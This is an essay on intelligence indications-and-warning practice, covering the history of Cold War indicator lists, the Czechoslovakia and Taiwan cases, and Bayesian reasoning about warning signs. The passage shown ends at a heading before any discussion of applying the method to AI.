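# Indications and warning: how intelligence services use lists of precursor signs, and whether such lists can work for AI

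## What indications and warning is

Indications and warning (I&W) is intelligence work aimed at detecting an attack while the adversary is still preparing it. Analysts list in advance the steps a hostile government would take on the way to war, such as calling up reservists, moving units out of barracks or bringing ammunition forward. They then search incoming reports for signs of these steps and tell political and military leaders what the signs seem to mean. British and American agencies developed the practice in the late 1940s, with the Soviet Union in mind. People who fear serious harm from artificial intelligence have recently begun to write similar lists, so the record of the original ones now matters outside the military.

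### Indicators and indications

Warning analysts distinguish between "indicator" and "indication", though the words are close in meaning in ordinary speech. *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a handbook by the American analyst Cynthia Grabo and the main source on the subject, defines an indicator as a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take in preparation for hostilities. Indicators are expectations, which analysts list before anything has happened. An indication is information that an adversary is taking such a step, or any other development that seems to help in judging what the adversary is likely to do.

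Thomas Patton's article *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, published in the CIA's in-house journal, gives an example from Cold War Moscow. Late-stage civil defence preparations were an indicator. If embassy staff on their daily rounds noticed that the fire engines had gone from their usual stations, that observation was an indication. An indication can be the absence of something, as here, or it can be a photograph, a diplomatic note or an agent's report. It can also be ambiguous or false.

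It helps to distinguish indicators from indications because they can be wrong for different reasons. An indicator is a claim about how the adversary behaves before a war, and analysts can be mistaken about that before any reports arrive. An indication is a claim about what is happening now, which can be wrong because the source lied or because the evidence has an innocent explanation, such as fire engines being out for repair.

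Patton defines an indicator more strictly than Grabo does, as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for hostilities. If a step is necessary and observers have a good view of it, its absence is strong evidence that no attack is coming, whereas the absence of a step the adversary may or may not take proves little. Most real lists have contained both kinds.

### Strategic and tactical warning

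Tactical warning, strictly defined, is what a commander at the front gets from radar or other sensors when the attacking forces are already moving. Strategic warning is an earlier judgement that hostile action is likely at some point. Analysts can sometimes reach it weeks or months ahead, for example when a large deployment has begun, and Grabo stresses that it does not depend on the attack being imminent. Grabo's public monograph *Warning Intelligence* (1987) distinguishes the two by what the recipient can still do. Tactical warning leaves almost no time to move defensive forces, while strategic warning leaves time for countermeasures, perhaps including diplomacy that prevents the conflict.

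The line between strategic and tactical warning is not always clear in practice. Grabo asks which kind a warning of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia would have been if it had been issued in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the troops crossed the border. Official definitions of strategic warning have also varied. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memorandum, limited the term to the earliest possible warning of military moves by the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea.

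Some specialists would drop the distinction between strategic and tactical warning. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, observed that American agencies had used the word "warning" inconsistently for decades. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph drawing on the warning literature and consultations with practitioners, Proctor (2024) argued that the strategic/tactical contrast causes misunderstanding, and proposed to define warning as a mission, as a communication and as a mindset. His complaint about inconsistent usage is fair, but the old contrast draws attention to how much time is left, which his terms do not emphasise. That time can shrink even when analysts do nothing wrong. In 1954 the United States estimated that it would have between thirty days and six months of warning of a full-scale Soviet attack that followed mobilisation, and that by 1957 there might be only hours of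 warning, or no specific warning beyond radar.

### Capability and intention

A capability is what an adversary could do with the forces it has, while an intention is what it has decided to do. An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should estimate only capabilities, because a commander risks disaster if he prepares for what he guesses the enemy wants instead of what it can do. Grabo accepts the rule for commanders in the field but rejects it for national intelligence, where presidents and legislators want to know what is going to happen and judge the agencies by the answer.

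She also disputes the assumption behind the rule, that analysts can count capabilities but can only guess at intentions. Capabilities are hard to count. In the 1950s American agencies considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces. They usually underestimated ground forces during a build-up, and Chinese deployments to Manchuria in late 1950 were probably at least double most estimates of the time. In Vietnam and Laos, analysts could often forecast a communist offensive several days ahead, but they struggled to estimate how many supplies had reached the units that would carry it out.

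She argues that the scale of a military build-up is evidence of intent, often the best there is. Large and sudden preparations are expensive and disrupt a country, so governments seldom undertake them without expecting to use force. She asks the reader to imagine the German High Command in spring 1944 watching Allied forces gather in Britain and wondering whether their purpose could be known.

That example is easy, as she admits, because the two sides were already at war. In peacetime a government may mass troops to frighten a neighbour into concessions, and this can look much like preparing to attack. Grabo replies that if the state would have attacked had its demands failed, it did intend to attack, even if the neighbour gave way. This is reasonable, but it does not cover a state that would have backed down, or one whose leader is still undecided. The DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence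 Warning* (1992) points out that early in a crisis the leader may not have decided yet, and analysts cannot discover a decision that nobody has made. (The DCI, or Director of Central Intelligence, then headed the CIA and coordinated the other agencies.) Analysts can still say how likely various decisions have become.

### Why warning is a judgement

Grabo describes warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late". She therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask, after a surprise, whether the government "had warning", as if warning were something it either received or didn't. A jury may acquit despite extensive evidence because the key witness is unreliable, the evidence is circumstantial or the defendant has never done such a thing before, and an intelligence agency may discount a long list of indications for the same reasons. At other times, a few facts have been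 enough to persuade the right people.

Analysts should therefore express a warning as a probability, and Grabo advises leaders not to demand more certainty than the subject allows. Proctor, however, describes the warning mindset as a focus on possibilities over probabilities. *Watchman for All Seasons*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, similarly describes warning as the steady contemplation, and sometimes the "courageous advocacy", of ominous cases. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different stages of the work. Someone has to take an unlikely attack seriously enough to look for evidence of it before it makes sense to ask how probable the evidence makes it.

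Grabo's most contentious claim is that, over many crises, a minority of analysts scattered across all the agencies came closest to the truth, and that bringing in more people tended to dilute the conclusion. But the crises that historians and investigators study most closely are largely those in which the majority was wrong, so we cannot learn from them how often lone dissenters raised false alarms.

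Grabo treats it as an axiom that warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker, who "must know that he has been warned". A judgement that an analyst never shares, or that appears only on page nine of a bulletin, is therefore not a warning. Grabo adds that the policymaker must trust the people warning him enough to act.

### The American institutions

Governments had always tried to foresee attacks, but a specialised search for early signs of one began with the Cold War. Pearl Harbor had shown Americans that a war could start without a declaration, and long-range weapons made another surprise attack more dangerous. After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in March 1948, British and American analysts looked for signs that the Red Army would move on Berlin. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of the archival history *The Next War*, the British sent Washington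 a "check list" for assessing Soviet intentions in East Germany. American officials seem to have expanded it into a list of 112 indicators, which London's Joint Intelligence Committee then cut to 81.

A list is of little use unless someone checks incoming reports against it. In late 1949 the American agencies each named "Check List officers" to do this, and the State Department pressed for a proper committee to compare the items and weigh them together. Officials there also worried that an approved list might lead to "a mechanical handling of the watching process", a concern that has persisted ever since. Negotiations over the committee's charter were still under way when North Korea attacked the South in June 1950. That autumn the agencies formally established the Watch Committee to alert the government to any Soviet or communist intention to start a war.

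In 1954 the committee acquired a permanent staff, the National Indications Center. Patton describes a centre of twenty-five people with a duty officer on hand around the clock, and a weekly routine:

- From Friday to Monday the centre and the agencies screened reports, and on Monday afternoon the centre drew up a preliminary agenda.
- On Tuesday each agency held its own preparatory meeting.
- On Wednesday morning the committee, made up of senior officers from the main agencies, reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions at the table.
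- On Friday the printed report went out, and the cycle began again.

Patton concedes that the routine was ponderous, but he thought it trained the members to agree quickly. Once, a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was called to meet. The National Security Council also gave the committee knowledge of American operations abroad. Without that knowledge, analysts might have mistaken a Soviet reaction to an American move for preparation to attack.

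The committee lasted twenty-five years. By the early 1970s its critics complained that it had never really changed how it worked and that its reports included only what all its members could agree on. On 3 March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts took its place, under a Special Assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence. The new staff could give its own interpretation and note disagreements instead of seeking consensus.

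The Director had already begun issuing Alert Memoranda after the agencies failed to give clear warning of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. These short papers explicitly warned national leaders of a possible crisis. *National Intelligence Warning*, an in-house article from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, counts about 24 of them between September 1974 and August 1976. The Director then issued no more for over two years. In August 1978 the staff of the House intelligence committee called for a single focus of leadership on warning, and the Director created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, first held by Richard Lehman. The Special Assistant's position was dormant by then.

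In 1992 the DCI Task Force, which heard forty-seven experienced witnesses, praised the officer's work but called the post a "token approach" because the Director had never given it enough authority or support. The panel added that no bureaucratic solution had worked for long. *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that the Director of National Intelligence, who had by then taken over the coordinating role, eliminated the post in 2011. Kimmelman takes the date from an article by the intelligence scholar John Gentry.

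These reorganisations reflect a disagreement about whether warning needs specialists. The CIA's analytic directorate long held that "every analyst is a warning analyst", a phrase that appears in the introduction to an essay by Jack Davis, a veteran of the agency. On this view, regional experts know their countries best, and a separate group of warning specialists will raise too many false alarms. Patton recognised that danger and relied on joint review to limit it. Grabo answered that analysts who must report each day's news have no time to reread fragments from two months earlier, which often contain the evidence. Indications may even become less frequent in the last ten days or so before an attack, which could falsely reassure someone who follows only the latest reports. The task force agreed with her, arguing that warning analysts find threats more often because they set out to find them.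 That is a plausible reason to keep some specialists, though the same habit would also produce more false alarms.

### Grabo and her handbook

Grabo was a graduate student at the University of Chicago when Army Intelligence recruited her shortly after Pearl Harbor. She specialised in strategic warning from 1949. She was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, then moved to its successor, and retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency in December 1979. The agency published her *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* as a classified text in three volumes between 1972 and 1974, to train analysts and their supervisors. The Joint Military Intelligence College issued a condensed, unclassified edition, *Anticipating Surprise*, in December 2002.

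No other source describes the method in such detail from such long service. As far as Grabo knew, she was the first working analyst to try to turn the experience of warning into a body of guidance. That guidance is limited by its examples, which come largely from the Second World War and the Cold War and nearly all concern states with armies that an outsider can watch. Grabo is also an advocate for the method. She speaks of its "demonstrably good record" and recalls a colleague's remark that analysts using it had forecast the North Korean attack of 1950, yet she writes in her monograph that the same attack caught the agencies largely by surprise. Both statements can be true if a few people foresaw the attack and their institutions did not listen, but in that case the method deserves less credit than the forecast.

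### From list to response

A government can be surprised despite a correct forecast because avoiding surprise depends on several stages, and good work at one does not make up for failure at another. Analysts must first have listed the relevant steps. Collection by agents, intercept stations, cameras and diplomats must then pick up signs of those steps. Analysts must judge what the signs mean and convey that judgement in a warning that a leader understands and believes. Finally, the leader must respond in time.

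Practitioners mostly attribute warning failures to what happens after information is collected. The 1992 panel claimed that no major American warning failure in fifty years came from a simple lack of information. Grabo blames faulty analysis for most failures but allows that slow or inadequate collection caused some. She adds that the two are hard to separate, because an agency that does not take a threat seriously will not send anyone to look for it.

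The last link makes the others harder to score, because a government that heeds a warning may deter the attack, making the warning look mistaken. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba because it thought an American attack likely, and Grabo believes that it was. A Soviet analyst who had predicted that attack would have been right about American intentions, even though no attack took place.

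## How an indicator list is built and revised

The indicator lists that followed the British check list on East Germany were much broader. According to Grabo, their compilers usually treated the communist countries as a single "Sino-Soviet Bloc" and made little effort to distinguish what the Soviet Union might do from what China or North Korea might.

In the 1950s analysts and field commands added special lists for Southeast Asia, the Taiwan Strait and Berlin, mostly for their own use. Towards the end of the decade the agencies began trying to replace these with single lists that they all agreed on. They also wrote separate lists for the Soviet Union and China, which had fallen out and had different kinds of armed forces.

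The US Air Force's *Indications List*, a formerly secret document from the early Cold War, shows what such a list looks like. Air Force intelligence compiled its 373 numbered items from existing lists. The first 290 are signs that the Soviet Union is preparing for general war, and they cover the armed forces, science, civil defence, transport, politics, the economy, propaganda and subversion. The other 83 are signs specifically of an atomic air attack on the continental United States.

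### Where the items come from

One of the three sources Grabo names for an indicator list is logic, together with long historical precedent. Whatever its doctrine, a country that plans to attack must at least supply its forces, alert or move them, and give the order. Most governments will also prepare their people for war, and if they expect a long one, they may start shifting the economy toward war production before it begins. These steps apply to nearly every country, so they give a collector little idea of where to look.

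More specific items come from the adversary's military doctrine and habits, and Grabo attributes most refinements in the lists to growing knowledge of these. Where that knowledge was missing, the list had gaps. Patton, introduced in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1959) as a pioneer of the field, admitted that he and his colleagues had produced nothing really satisfactory on Soviet missiles. He hoped to fill this gap once the Americans had more experience with their own missiles and more information about Soviet ones. Working from one's own practice is a reasonable way to start, but it can mislead if the other side does things differently.

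The remaining source is what the adversary did in a recent crisis, and Grabo thinks no amount of theory can replace it. She prefers crises that ended in fighting, because if a crisis fades away, analysts can never be sure which of the things they saw were real preparations for war. She also prefers recent crises, because armies change. The Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 was invaluable to study, but she warned against treating it as an absolute guide to what China would do next time.

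According to Patton, compilers chose among the candidates by asking which steps were essential, and which of them would follow only, or most probably, from a decision to fight. They also asked what information they would accept as evidence that a step was under way. They looked for actions that might show that Soviet leaders were considering war, and for ways to tell precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack.

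Defensive precautions are especially hard to tell from preparations for an attack. The Air Force list includes air-raid shelters, blackout rehearsals and the evacuation of military families from border areas. A government planning to attack would do these things because it expected retaliation, but a government that only feared an American attack would do them too.

### From a heading to observable acts

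"Mobilisation" is too broad a heading to be much help to someone collecting information. Grabo says that a list might replace it with a dozen or more specific actions, and the Air Force list does something similar. Its items include:

- recalling men who have recently left the forces
- keeping conscripts beyond their discharge date, or calling up the next group early
- replacing young men in static guard units with older ones
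- taking men of military age out of industry
- calling up anyone with experience at sea.

Patton wanted indicator lists to include minor signs because several of them together could reveal a major step that nobody had observed directly. A traveller, for example, is unlikely to see a mobilisation order but might notice that the sentries are older than before.

He planned several kinds of list. A general list would state the major actions in broad terms, and functional lists would go into detail on subjects such as ground forces, military medicine and the weather service. Other lists would suit particular sources, such as a list of things that people travelling through the Soviet Union by train might see from the window. Target lists would name the installations and units to watch, including some where any activity at all would matter.

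Patton expected the complete set to be massive, so he also planned a one-sheet version of each list. Grabo reports that agencies found it useful to issue brief lists of the actions that would be of most immediate concern if they occurred. A short list is easier to remember, but it leaves out the minor signs that a collector is most likely to come across.

Long lists can contain overlapping items. The Air Force compilers listed the early completion of training programmes, followed by final inspections, separately for the air force, the army and the navy. That makes sense if the three services act independently, but one order from Moscow could make all three items come true. The compilers also listed the gathering of rail and other transport for military use twice, in nearly identical words. Anyone who simply counted the items that had come true would count some events more than once.

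The items also vary greatly in how much they reveal. The compilers listed the movement of large quantities of burn ointment (item 368) among the signs of an atomic task force assembling at a launching base. An increase in the number of women working in industry (item 253) has many peacetime causes. Diagnosticity, which is how far a sign should change an analyst's estimate, needs separate treatment.

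Many entries begin with "unusual" or "increased", so a collector can recognise them only by knowing the baseline, or how often such things happen in ordinary times. The baseline can also rise. An early Cold War paper released by the NSA noted that troops massing in border areas, stockpiling and sharp diplomatic exchanges had once been classical indications, but that by then the Soviet Union did all of these constantly, which had created a permanent state of tension.

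### Why most of a list never comes true

Grabo thinks that even in a crisis with a great national mobilisation, a government may take only a relatively small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and that the best collection system would observe a still smaller fraction. Suppose, hypothetically, that a list has 300 items, the adversary carries out 60 of them, and collection detects a quarter of those. Analysts would then see only 15 signs, or one item in twenty, from a country about to attack, so a mostly blank list shouldn't reassure them.

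For example, in the spring and summer of 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, along with tanks and the equipment for whole missile regiments. Grabo writes that not even a rumour of the movement within the Soviet Union reached the West. American analysts noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel on to Cuba by ship.

Good access to sources doesn't guarantee better warning. Western agencies had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world, but the closure of the border through the city in August 1961 surprised them almost completely. Grabo concedes that the available indications had pointed instead to a closure of the border between East Germany and Berlin as a whole. Analysts had examined the indications carefully but were too confident that their sources would reveal any plan.

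Some of the most important steps, especially those just before an attack, are the least likely to be detected in time. Grabo would still keep them on the list, since a source may learn of one by luck. This is a good reason if the list is meant to guide collection, because leaving out an item does more harm than including it. But keeping them causes trouble if people also use the list to reassure themselves, because a lack of reports about a step that collectors could not have seen is almost no evidence that the step wasn't taken. A list meant for both purposes would need to mark the steps that are hard to detect.

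### Czechoslovakia and the end of time phases

Compilers once sorted indicators by how long before an attack they expected to see them. Patton described four groups:

- long-range actions, which built up particular military capabilities
- medium-range actions, which might accompany a decision to ready the country or its forces for any eventuality
- short-range actions, such as alerting or positioning forces for specific operations
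- immediate actions, which might accompany an attack or come just before it.

He hoped the grouping would separate general military improvement, which did not commit Moscow to war, from the urgent and costly steps that did, and would give some idea of how soon an attack might come.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia showed the problem with using the groups to judge how soon an attack will come. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning and the Role of Intelligence*, the crisis began in January 1968, when the country's communist leaders launched dramatic political, economic and social reforms. Grabo reports that Moscow mobilised some of the units that later invaded and moved them to the border on 7 and 8 May. On 9 May one regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition, which its commanders then withdrew. The units stayed ready for more than three months before crossing the border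 on the night of 20 August.

Issuing ammunition looks like something an army does in its last few days before fighting. An analyst who relied on the phases could have forecast an invasion for the middle of May and, when it did not happen, dismissed the troops at the border as a bluff. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, the Soviet army compressed all its preparations into a few days. Reporting lags add to the difficulty, because a step that seems recent may have begun weeks before anyone learned of it.

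At least one late sign in 1968 did point to the invasion. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*, a report on documents the agency had released, says the CIA warned on 2 August that an invasion could come two weeks later. On 20 August the agency noted that Soviet leaders had broken off their holidays for an emergency meeting, and it thought an invasion was the likely reason. The troops crossed the border that night. The leaders' return came when a short-range sign should, but it gave only hours of warning.

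By the time Grabo wrote, most lists had dropped the distinction between long-term and short-term preparations. Compilers had also removed some items that were too remote from any attack, such as the start of a programme to build large numbers of submarines. Grabo accepts that some preparations take longer than others, but she objects to deciding in advance when each will appear.

Grabo counts the preparations for the invasion among the most useful evidence since 1945 on how the Soviet Union mobilised and supplied its forces, and compilers used them to make several refinements to the Soviet and Warsaw Pact lists. Old files also helped during the crisis. For ten years hardly anyone had asked for studies of how Moscow reacted to the Hungarian revolt, until interest revived in the summer of 1968. Grabo therefore urged offices to keep records of past crises, including reviews of how analysts had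 judged the evidence at the time.

A list revised after the latest crisis may include signs peculiar to that crisis. Grabo warns that every crisis produces actions that no list had anticipated and that may never occur again. Occupying an ally also differs from fighting NATO, so compilers had to decide which of the 1968 preparations would recur in a larger war. Patton noted that lists quite often became obsolete quickly, even when no crisis had exposed their faults.

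### A current example: Taiwan

Analysts outside government now publish indicator lists for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. One of the most detailed is in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (Culver, 2022). Culver, who worked on East Asia for thirty-five years as a CIA analyst and manager, was responding to claims that China might attack as early as 2024. He argued that an invasion would require preparations too large to hide.

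His list draws on all of Grabo's sources. Logically, a long war would use up huge stocks of missiles and rockets, so factories would have to increase output beforehand. A leaked recording of a mobilisation exercise in Guangdong province provides evidence of Chinese practice. Officials there planned for hundreds of thousands of people, almost 1,000 ships and twenty airports. There is less evidence from real crises. China kept soldiers past their discharge dates in 2007 while putting pressure on Taiwan before elections there, but it has not fought a major war since 1979.

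Culver doesn't grade his items, but his reasons allow a rough sorting.

| Sign | Culver's timing before an invasion | How necessary? | How observable? | How ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in missile and munitions production | At least a year | Very, for a long war | Fairly, through satellite images of factories | Quite, since China is also arming for the long term |
| Halt to discharges across the armed forces | 6–12 months | Useful, but perhaps not essential | Highly, if officials announce it | Very, since China did it in 2007 without going to war |
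| Halt to most regular training, with maintenance of nearly all major equipment | 3–6 months | Probably, at least in part | Fairly, as a break in the usual pattern | Moderately, since training can stop for other reasons |
| National mobilisation | At least 3–4 months | Very, for a full invasion | Highly, through the Chinese media | Little, since China last ordered it in 1979 |
| Field hospitals near ports and airfields | None given | Very, if leaders expect heavy casualties | Fairly, from the air or on the ground | Little, since exercises rarely include them |
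| Tighter controls on moving money abroad | "Near-term" | Not essential | Highly, through banks and businesses | Very, since a financial crisis could prompt them |

National mobilisation is the strongest of these signs, but it would leave only a few months to respond. A rise in munitions output would come much earlier but be much easier to explain away. Culver's list also differs from Grabo's ideal because outsiders could easily see almost everything on it. It leaves out Xi Jinping's final decision, though that would be the most necessary step. This suits a public essay for readers without secret sources.

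Culver gives lead times, which seems to bring back the phases that Grabo's colleagues had dropped. But most of his figures are minimums. He claims that mobilisation must start at least three or four months before an invasion, which would still be true if China mobilised and then waited a year. Analysts cannot use such lead times to predict when an attack will come, but they can use them to rule out an early one if preparations have not begun. Culver did this in October 2022, pointing out that the economic and psychological preparations for a war in 2024 should already have begun and had not.

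No invasion came in 2024, which fits Culver's reading but is weak evidence for the list, because most years pass without an invasion whatever the signs show. His argument also depends on the steps being both necessary and visible. Armies can drastically shorten their preparations, as in Hungary in 1956, or hide them, as in Cuba in 1962. But a seaborne invasion against possible American intervention would be a far larger undertaking than either, and Grabo thought that the larger and riskier the venture, the more widely its effects would show, which supports Culver's argument.

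A reply published by the Gatestone Institute, an American advocacy group, argued that a Chinese first strike need not look like the Normandy landings and that Americans might not recognise it for months. This is a fair objection to using the list as a test for every kind of attack. Culver mentions blockades, quarantines of Taiwan's trade and the seizure of small Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast. Most of the signs in the table could be absent in those cases.

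The Australian Strategic Policy Institute ran wargames on four courses of action against Taiwan: subversion, quarantine, blockade and invasion. *The Taiwan scenarios 2*, its account of the warning signs, concluded that the early signs of any of them may be hard to tell from China's routine coercion. An item that is necessary for an invasion may be irrelevant to a quarantine, so each course of action needs its own list. Patton had noted a related problem in areas of local tension, where forces may already be as ready as they will ever be for a limited attack and only a political decision is missing.

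Later publishers have turned the Taiwan question into regular reports. *Warning intelligence report* (Casals, Nath and Sarkar, 2024), published by the defence intelligence company Janes, used 11 indicators to judge whether China would try to invade in the next six to twelve months. The July 2025 edition (Janes, 2025) also used 11 indicators and looked six to twelve months ahead. Both editions concluded that China would probably continue to prioritise intimidation. Keeping the question and the period fixed lets readers compare one edition with the next.

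Janes' *China very likely to balance coercive rhetoric against Taiwan with positive messaging* (2026) splits the broad question of whether China was preparing its people for war into three narrower ones: whether it was calling for the removal of Taiwan's government, calling for the protection of "Chinese" citizens on the island, or promoting a narrative that dehumanised Taiwanese people. Anyone who follows Chinese media can try to answer these questions. They are weaker on necessity, because a government that wanted surprise could keep its propaganda unchanged, and on ambiguity, because a government may also make threats only to intimidate.

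The Indo-Pacific Studies Center's *Risk Monitor Series · Issue No. 2* (2026) uses a shorter list of seven signs of coming military action, including mobilisation, a call-up of reserves and the dispersal of missiles. In its May issue, the centre found a possible match for one sign and flagged it for review without treating it as confirmed. The entry is little help in judging how likely war is, but it separates a report that fits an item from a finding that the step has happened.

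American intelligence agencies also make claims that no list of outward signs could support alone. Their latest annual threat assessment, quoted in The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* (2026), states that Chinese leaders do not currently plan an invasion in 2027. This is a judgement about intentions, and analysts would still need indicators to detect a change in those plans.

### What happened to the lists in daily work

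The agencies meant people to use their lists constantly. The CIA's *Support for IAC Watch Committee* (1958), a memorandum sent out with the General Indicator List, described the list as the basic document for everyone involved in warning, which to some degree meant all intelligence personnel. The memorandum named the officials who should receive any relevant information and explained whom to contact outside working hours.

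Grabo writes that collectors in the field did not always receive the indicator list, and that those who did simply kept it in the safe with their other documents. Headquarters almost never sent them questions about particular items on it. She thought that when something ominous began to happen, a collector needed to know exactly what to look for in his own area and to be excused from routine requests, and that rereading a general list would not help much. She saw more promise in lists for single cities or districts, written by people who knew the place in detail, but wrote that much remained to be done.

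Analysts at headquarters seldom consulted the list. Those who had helped write it knew almost automatically whether a report fitted an item. They had little reason to look at it in quiet periods, and Grabo estimated that a real warning crisis came perhaps twice a decade. Even in a crisis, she saw the list as a way to put events in perspective, and she insisted that ticking off items had never produced a warning.

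She preferred to follow events with a chronology, in which the analyst records every possible indication under the date it happened, however late the report arrives. This may reveal a pattern among events that seemed unconnected, such as several preparations that began in the same week. A chronology can also include oddities that the compilers of the list never imagined. Few analysts kept one, because it took so much time.

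Grabo suggests that writing indicator lists may have been the most useful part of having them, and that the time would probably not have been wasted even if the agencies had done nothing else with the lists. To agree on a list, analysts had to think through each step an adversary would probably take. Experts on foreign armies worked with warning analysts who understood how crises develop but were often "rather ignorant on the specifics". Beginners learned the most, but even experienced analysts learned something each time they revised a list.

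She offers this as a participant's impression, and because she worked in Washington, she knew the habits of analysts better than those of collectors abroad. Her explanation is plausible, though. If most of the benefit comes from drafting the list, much of it is lost when the drafters change jobs, because their successors inherit the document without the understanding behind it. An office that wanted to keep that understanding would have to make new analysts revise the list themselves, even when it did not seem out of date.

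## From observed indicators to a probability of attack

An analyst who has ticked fifteen items on a list of 300 still has to work out how likely an attack is. Counting the ticks, which Grabo thought would never produce a warning, is not enough, because a count ignores how much the items differ and overlap. It also means little without a baseline. Fifteen ticks are alarming if a quiet year produces three, but reassuring if it produces twenty.

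Reassuring judgements need the same care. The American agencies judged every day whether foreign forces were in their normal state, and Grabo admitted that these judgements could rest on very superficial knowledge. They were usually right anyway, because things are normal about 95 per cent of the time. An analyst with no reports could have done nearly as well by writing "normal" every day, so a long run of correct reassurances is poor evidence that an office would notice something abnormal.

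### The indications chronology

Grabo thought a properly prepared chronology, which lists events in the order they happened, was the most useful method of working with indications. Each entry takes only a line or two. Rumours and alleged plans are included alongside established facts, with a note on any that are doubtful. The analyst only needs to show that the entries might be connected. The chronology also includes actions by the analyst's own government and its allies, because these may explain what the adversary did.

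The date matters because reports arrive late and out of order. An invented example shows the effect:

| Event | Report received | Event happened |
|---|---|---|
| A border hospital sends patients home | 3 June | 29 May |
| An army recalls some of its reserve officers | 9 June | 28 May |
| Civilian rail freight stops on one line | 12 June | 29 May |
| A minister cancels a trip abroad | 12 June | 11 June |

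These four minor oddities were reported over ten days, but three of them happened within two days, which suggests that someone made a decision at the end of May. Grabo noted that a chronology can isolate when decisions were made in this way. She wanted unexplained reports included because, "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies".

Critics complained that chronologies linked events merely because they had happened at the same time. Grabo conceded that this was often fair when an analyst included everything to make a case, but she maintained that after a crisis people nearly always judged more of the information relevant than most had thought beforehand. Her claim is about crises that came to a head, and nobody goes back through the odd events of an uneventful period to ask how many were relevant, because no crisis followed.

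In the example, the three events in late May may come from one decision, but that decision could have been to hold an exercise. A chronology can show that signs are related without showing what they indicate. To judge that, the analyst has to ask how often the same events occur when no attack is coming.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the effect of new evidence on the chance that something is true. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

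odds of attack after seeing the sign = odds of attack before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a sign is. It is the probability of seeing the sign if an attack is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is coming. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a CIA article on the method, uses the example of foreign troops moving to a border area. If an analyst judges this to be twice as likely before a war as at other times, the ratio is 2, and an analyst who thought the chance of war was 1 per cent should raise it to about 2 per cent. If the troops would be equally likely to move in either case, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change, however dramatic the movement looks.

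In a longer example, also with invented numbers, analysts think there is a 1 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour in the next month. They then see the country recall reservists, halt military leave and open field hospitals. Each of these three signs has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if an attack is coming and a 20 per cent chance if not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4.

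| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No signs considered yet | 1 | 1% |
| One sign | 4 | about 4% |
| Two independent signs | 4 × 4 = 16 | about 14% |
| Three independent signs | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | about 39% |
| Three signs, all explained by one exercise | 4 | about 4% |

Three independent signs together raise the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 64:99, which is 64 chances in 163, or 39 per cent. Signs are independent in this sense if seeing one makes the others no more likely, both in peacetime and when an attack is coming.

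The last row describes a country whose army always recalls reservists, stops leave and opens hospitals together, and does so in every large exercise. In any peacetime month there is a 20 per cent chance that such an exercise is under way, and before an attack there is an 80 per cent chance that the army takes the same three steps. An analyst who has seen one of the signs can predict the other two, so they add no evidence. The combined ratio stays at 4 and the probability of attack at about 4 per cent.

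Most real cases would lie between these extremes. Suppose that once the first sign has appeared, each of the others follows 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 70 per cent of the time in peace. The second and third signs then have a ratio of only about 1.3 each, and the probability rises to about 6 per cent. This is much closer to the figure for one exercise than to the figure for independent signs, although the list would show three ticks in every case.

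The number of signs observed matters less than how strong each one is. Ten independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would raise a 1 per cent chance of attack to only about 2.6 per cent, while a single sign with a ratio of 50 would raise it to about 34 per cent. A long list of minor economic changes can therefore be weaker evidence than one good report about ammunition.

Analysts can rarely measure these ratios. Grabo pointed out that weather forecasters and insurers have many similar cases to draw on, whereas each warning problem is partly unique. The numbers are therefore degrees of belief, and better mathematics cannot make them more accurate than the information behind them. The denominator is a further difficulty. Studies of past attacks can show which signs appeared beforehand, but analysts also need to know how often the same signs appeared when no attack followed. An adversary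 can change that figure by holding military exercises more often, as Egypt did before the 1973 war.

### Putting the result into words

Once analysts have a probability, they need to convey it. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote America's national intelligence estimates, found to his consternation that colleagues who had drafted estimates together understood words such as "probable" and "unlikely" quite differently. He tried to assign a range of percentages to each group of words, but the agencies never formally accepted his scheme. Grabo gives one version of such a scale:

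- near certainty: 90–99 per cent
- probable: 60–90 per cent
- even chance: 40–60 per cent
- improbable: 10–40 per cent
- near impossibility: 1–10 per cent.

On this scale the 39 per cent chance of attack in the worked example is "improbable", and the 4 per cent chance is a "near impossibility". A minister who read that an attack was improbable might take the threat less seriously than one who read that it had a 39 per cent chance. The bottom band also covers both a 1 per cent risk and a 9 per cent risk, and that ninefold difference may be the one that matters most when an attack would be a catastrophe.

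Grabo observed that indications analysts seldom gave odds of about even, perhaps because they felt a warning document should reach a judgement. She valued probabilities mainly because they forced analysts to commit themselves, and cared much less whether the figure was 65 or 75 per cent. In her view, one of the most common "crimes" in warning was to list several possible courses of action without indicating which was most likely.

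### What an absent sign is worth

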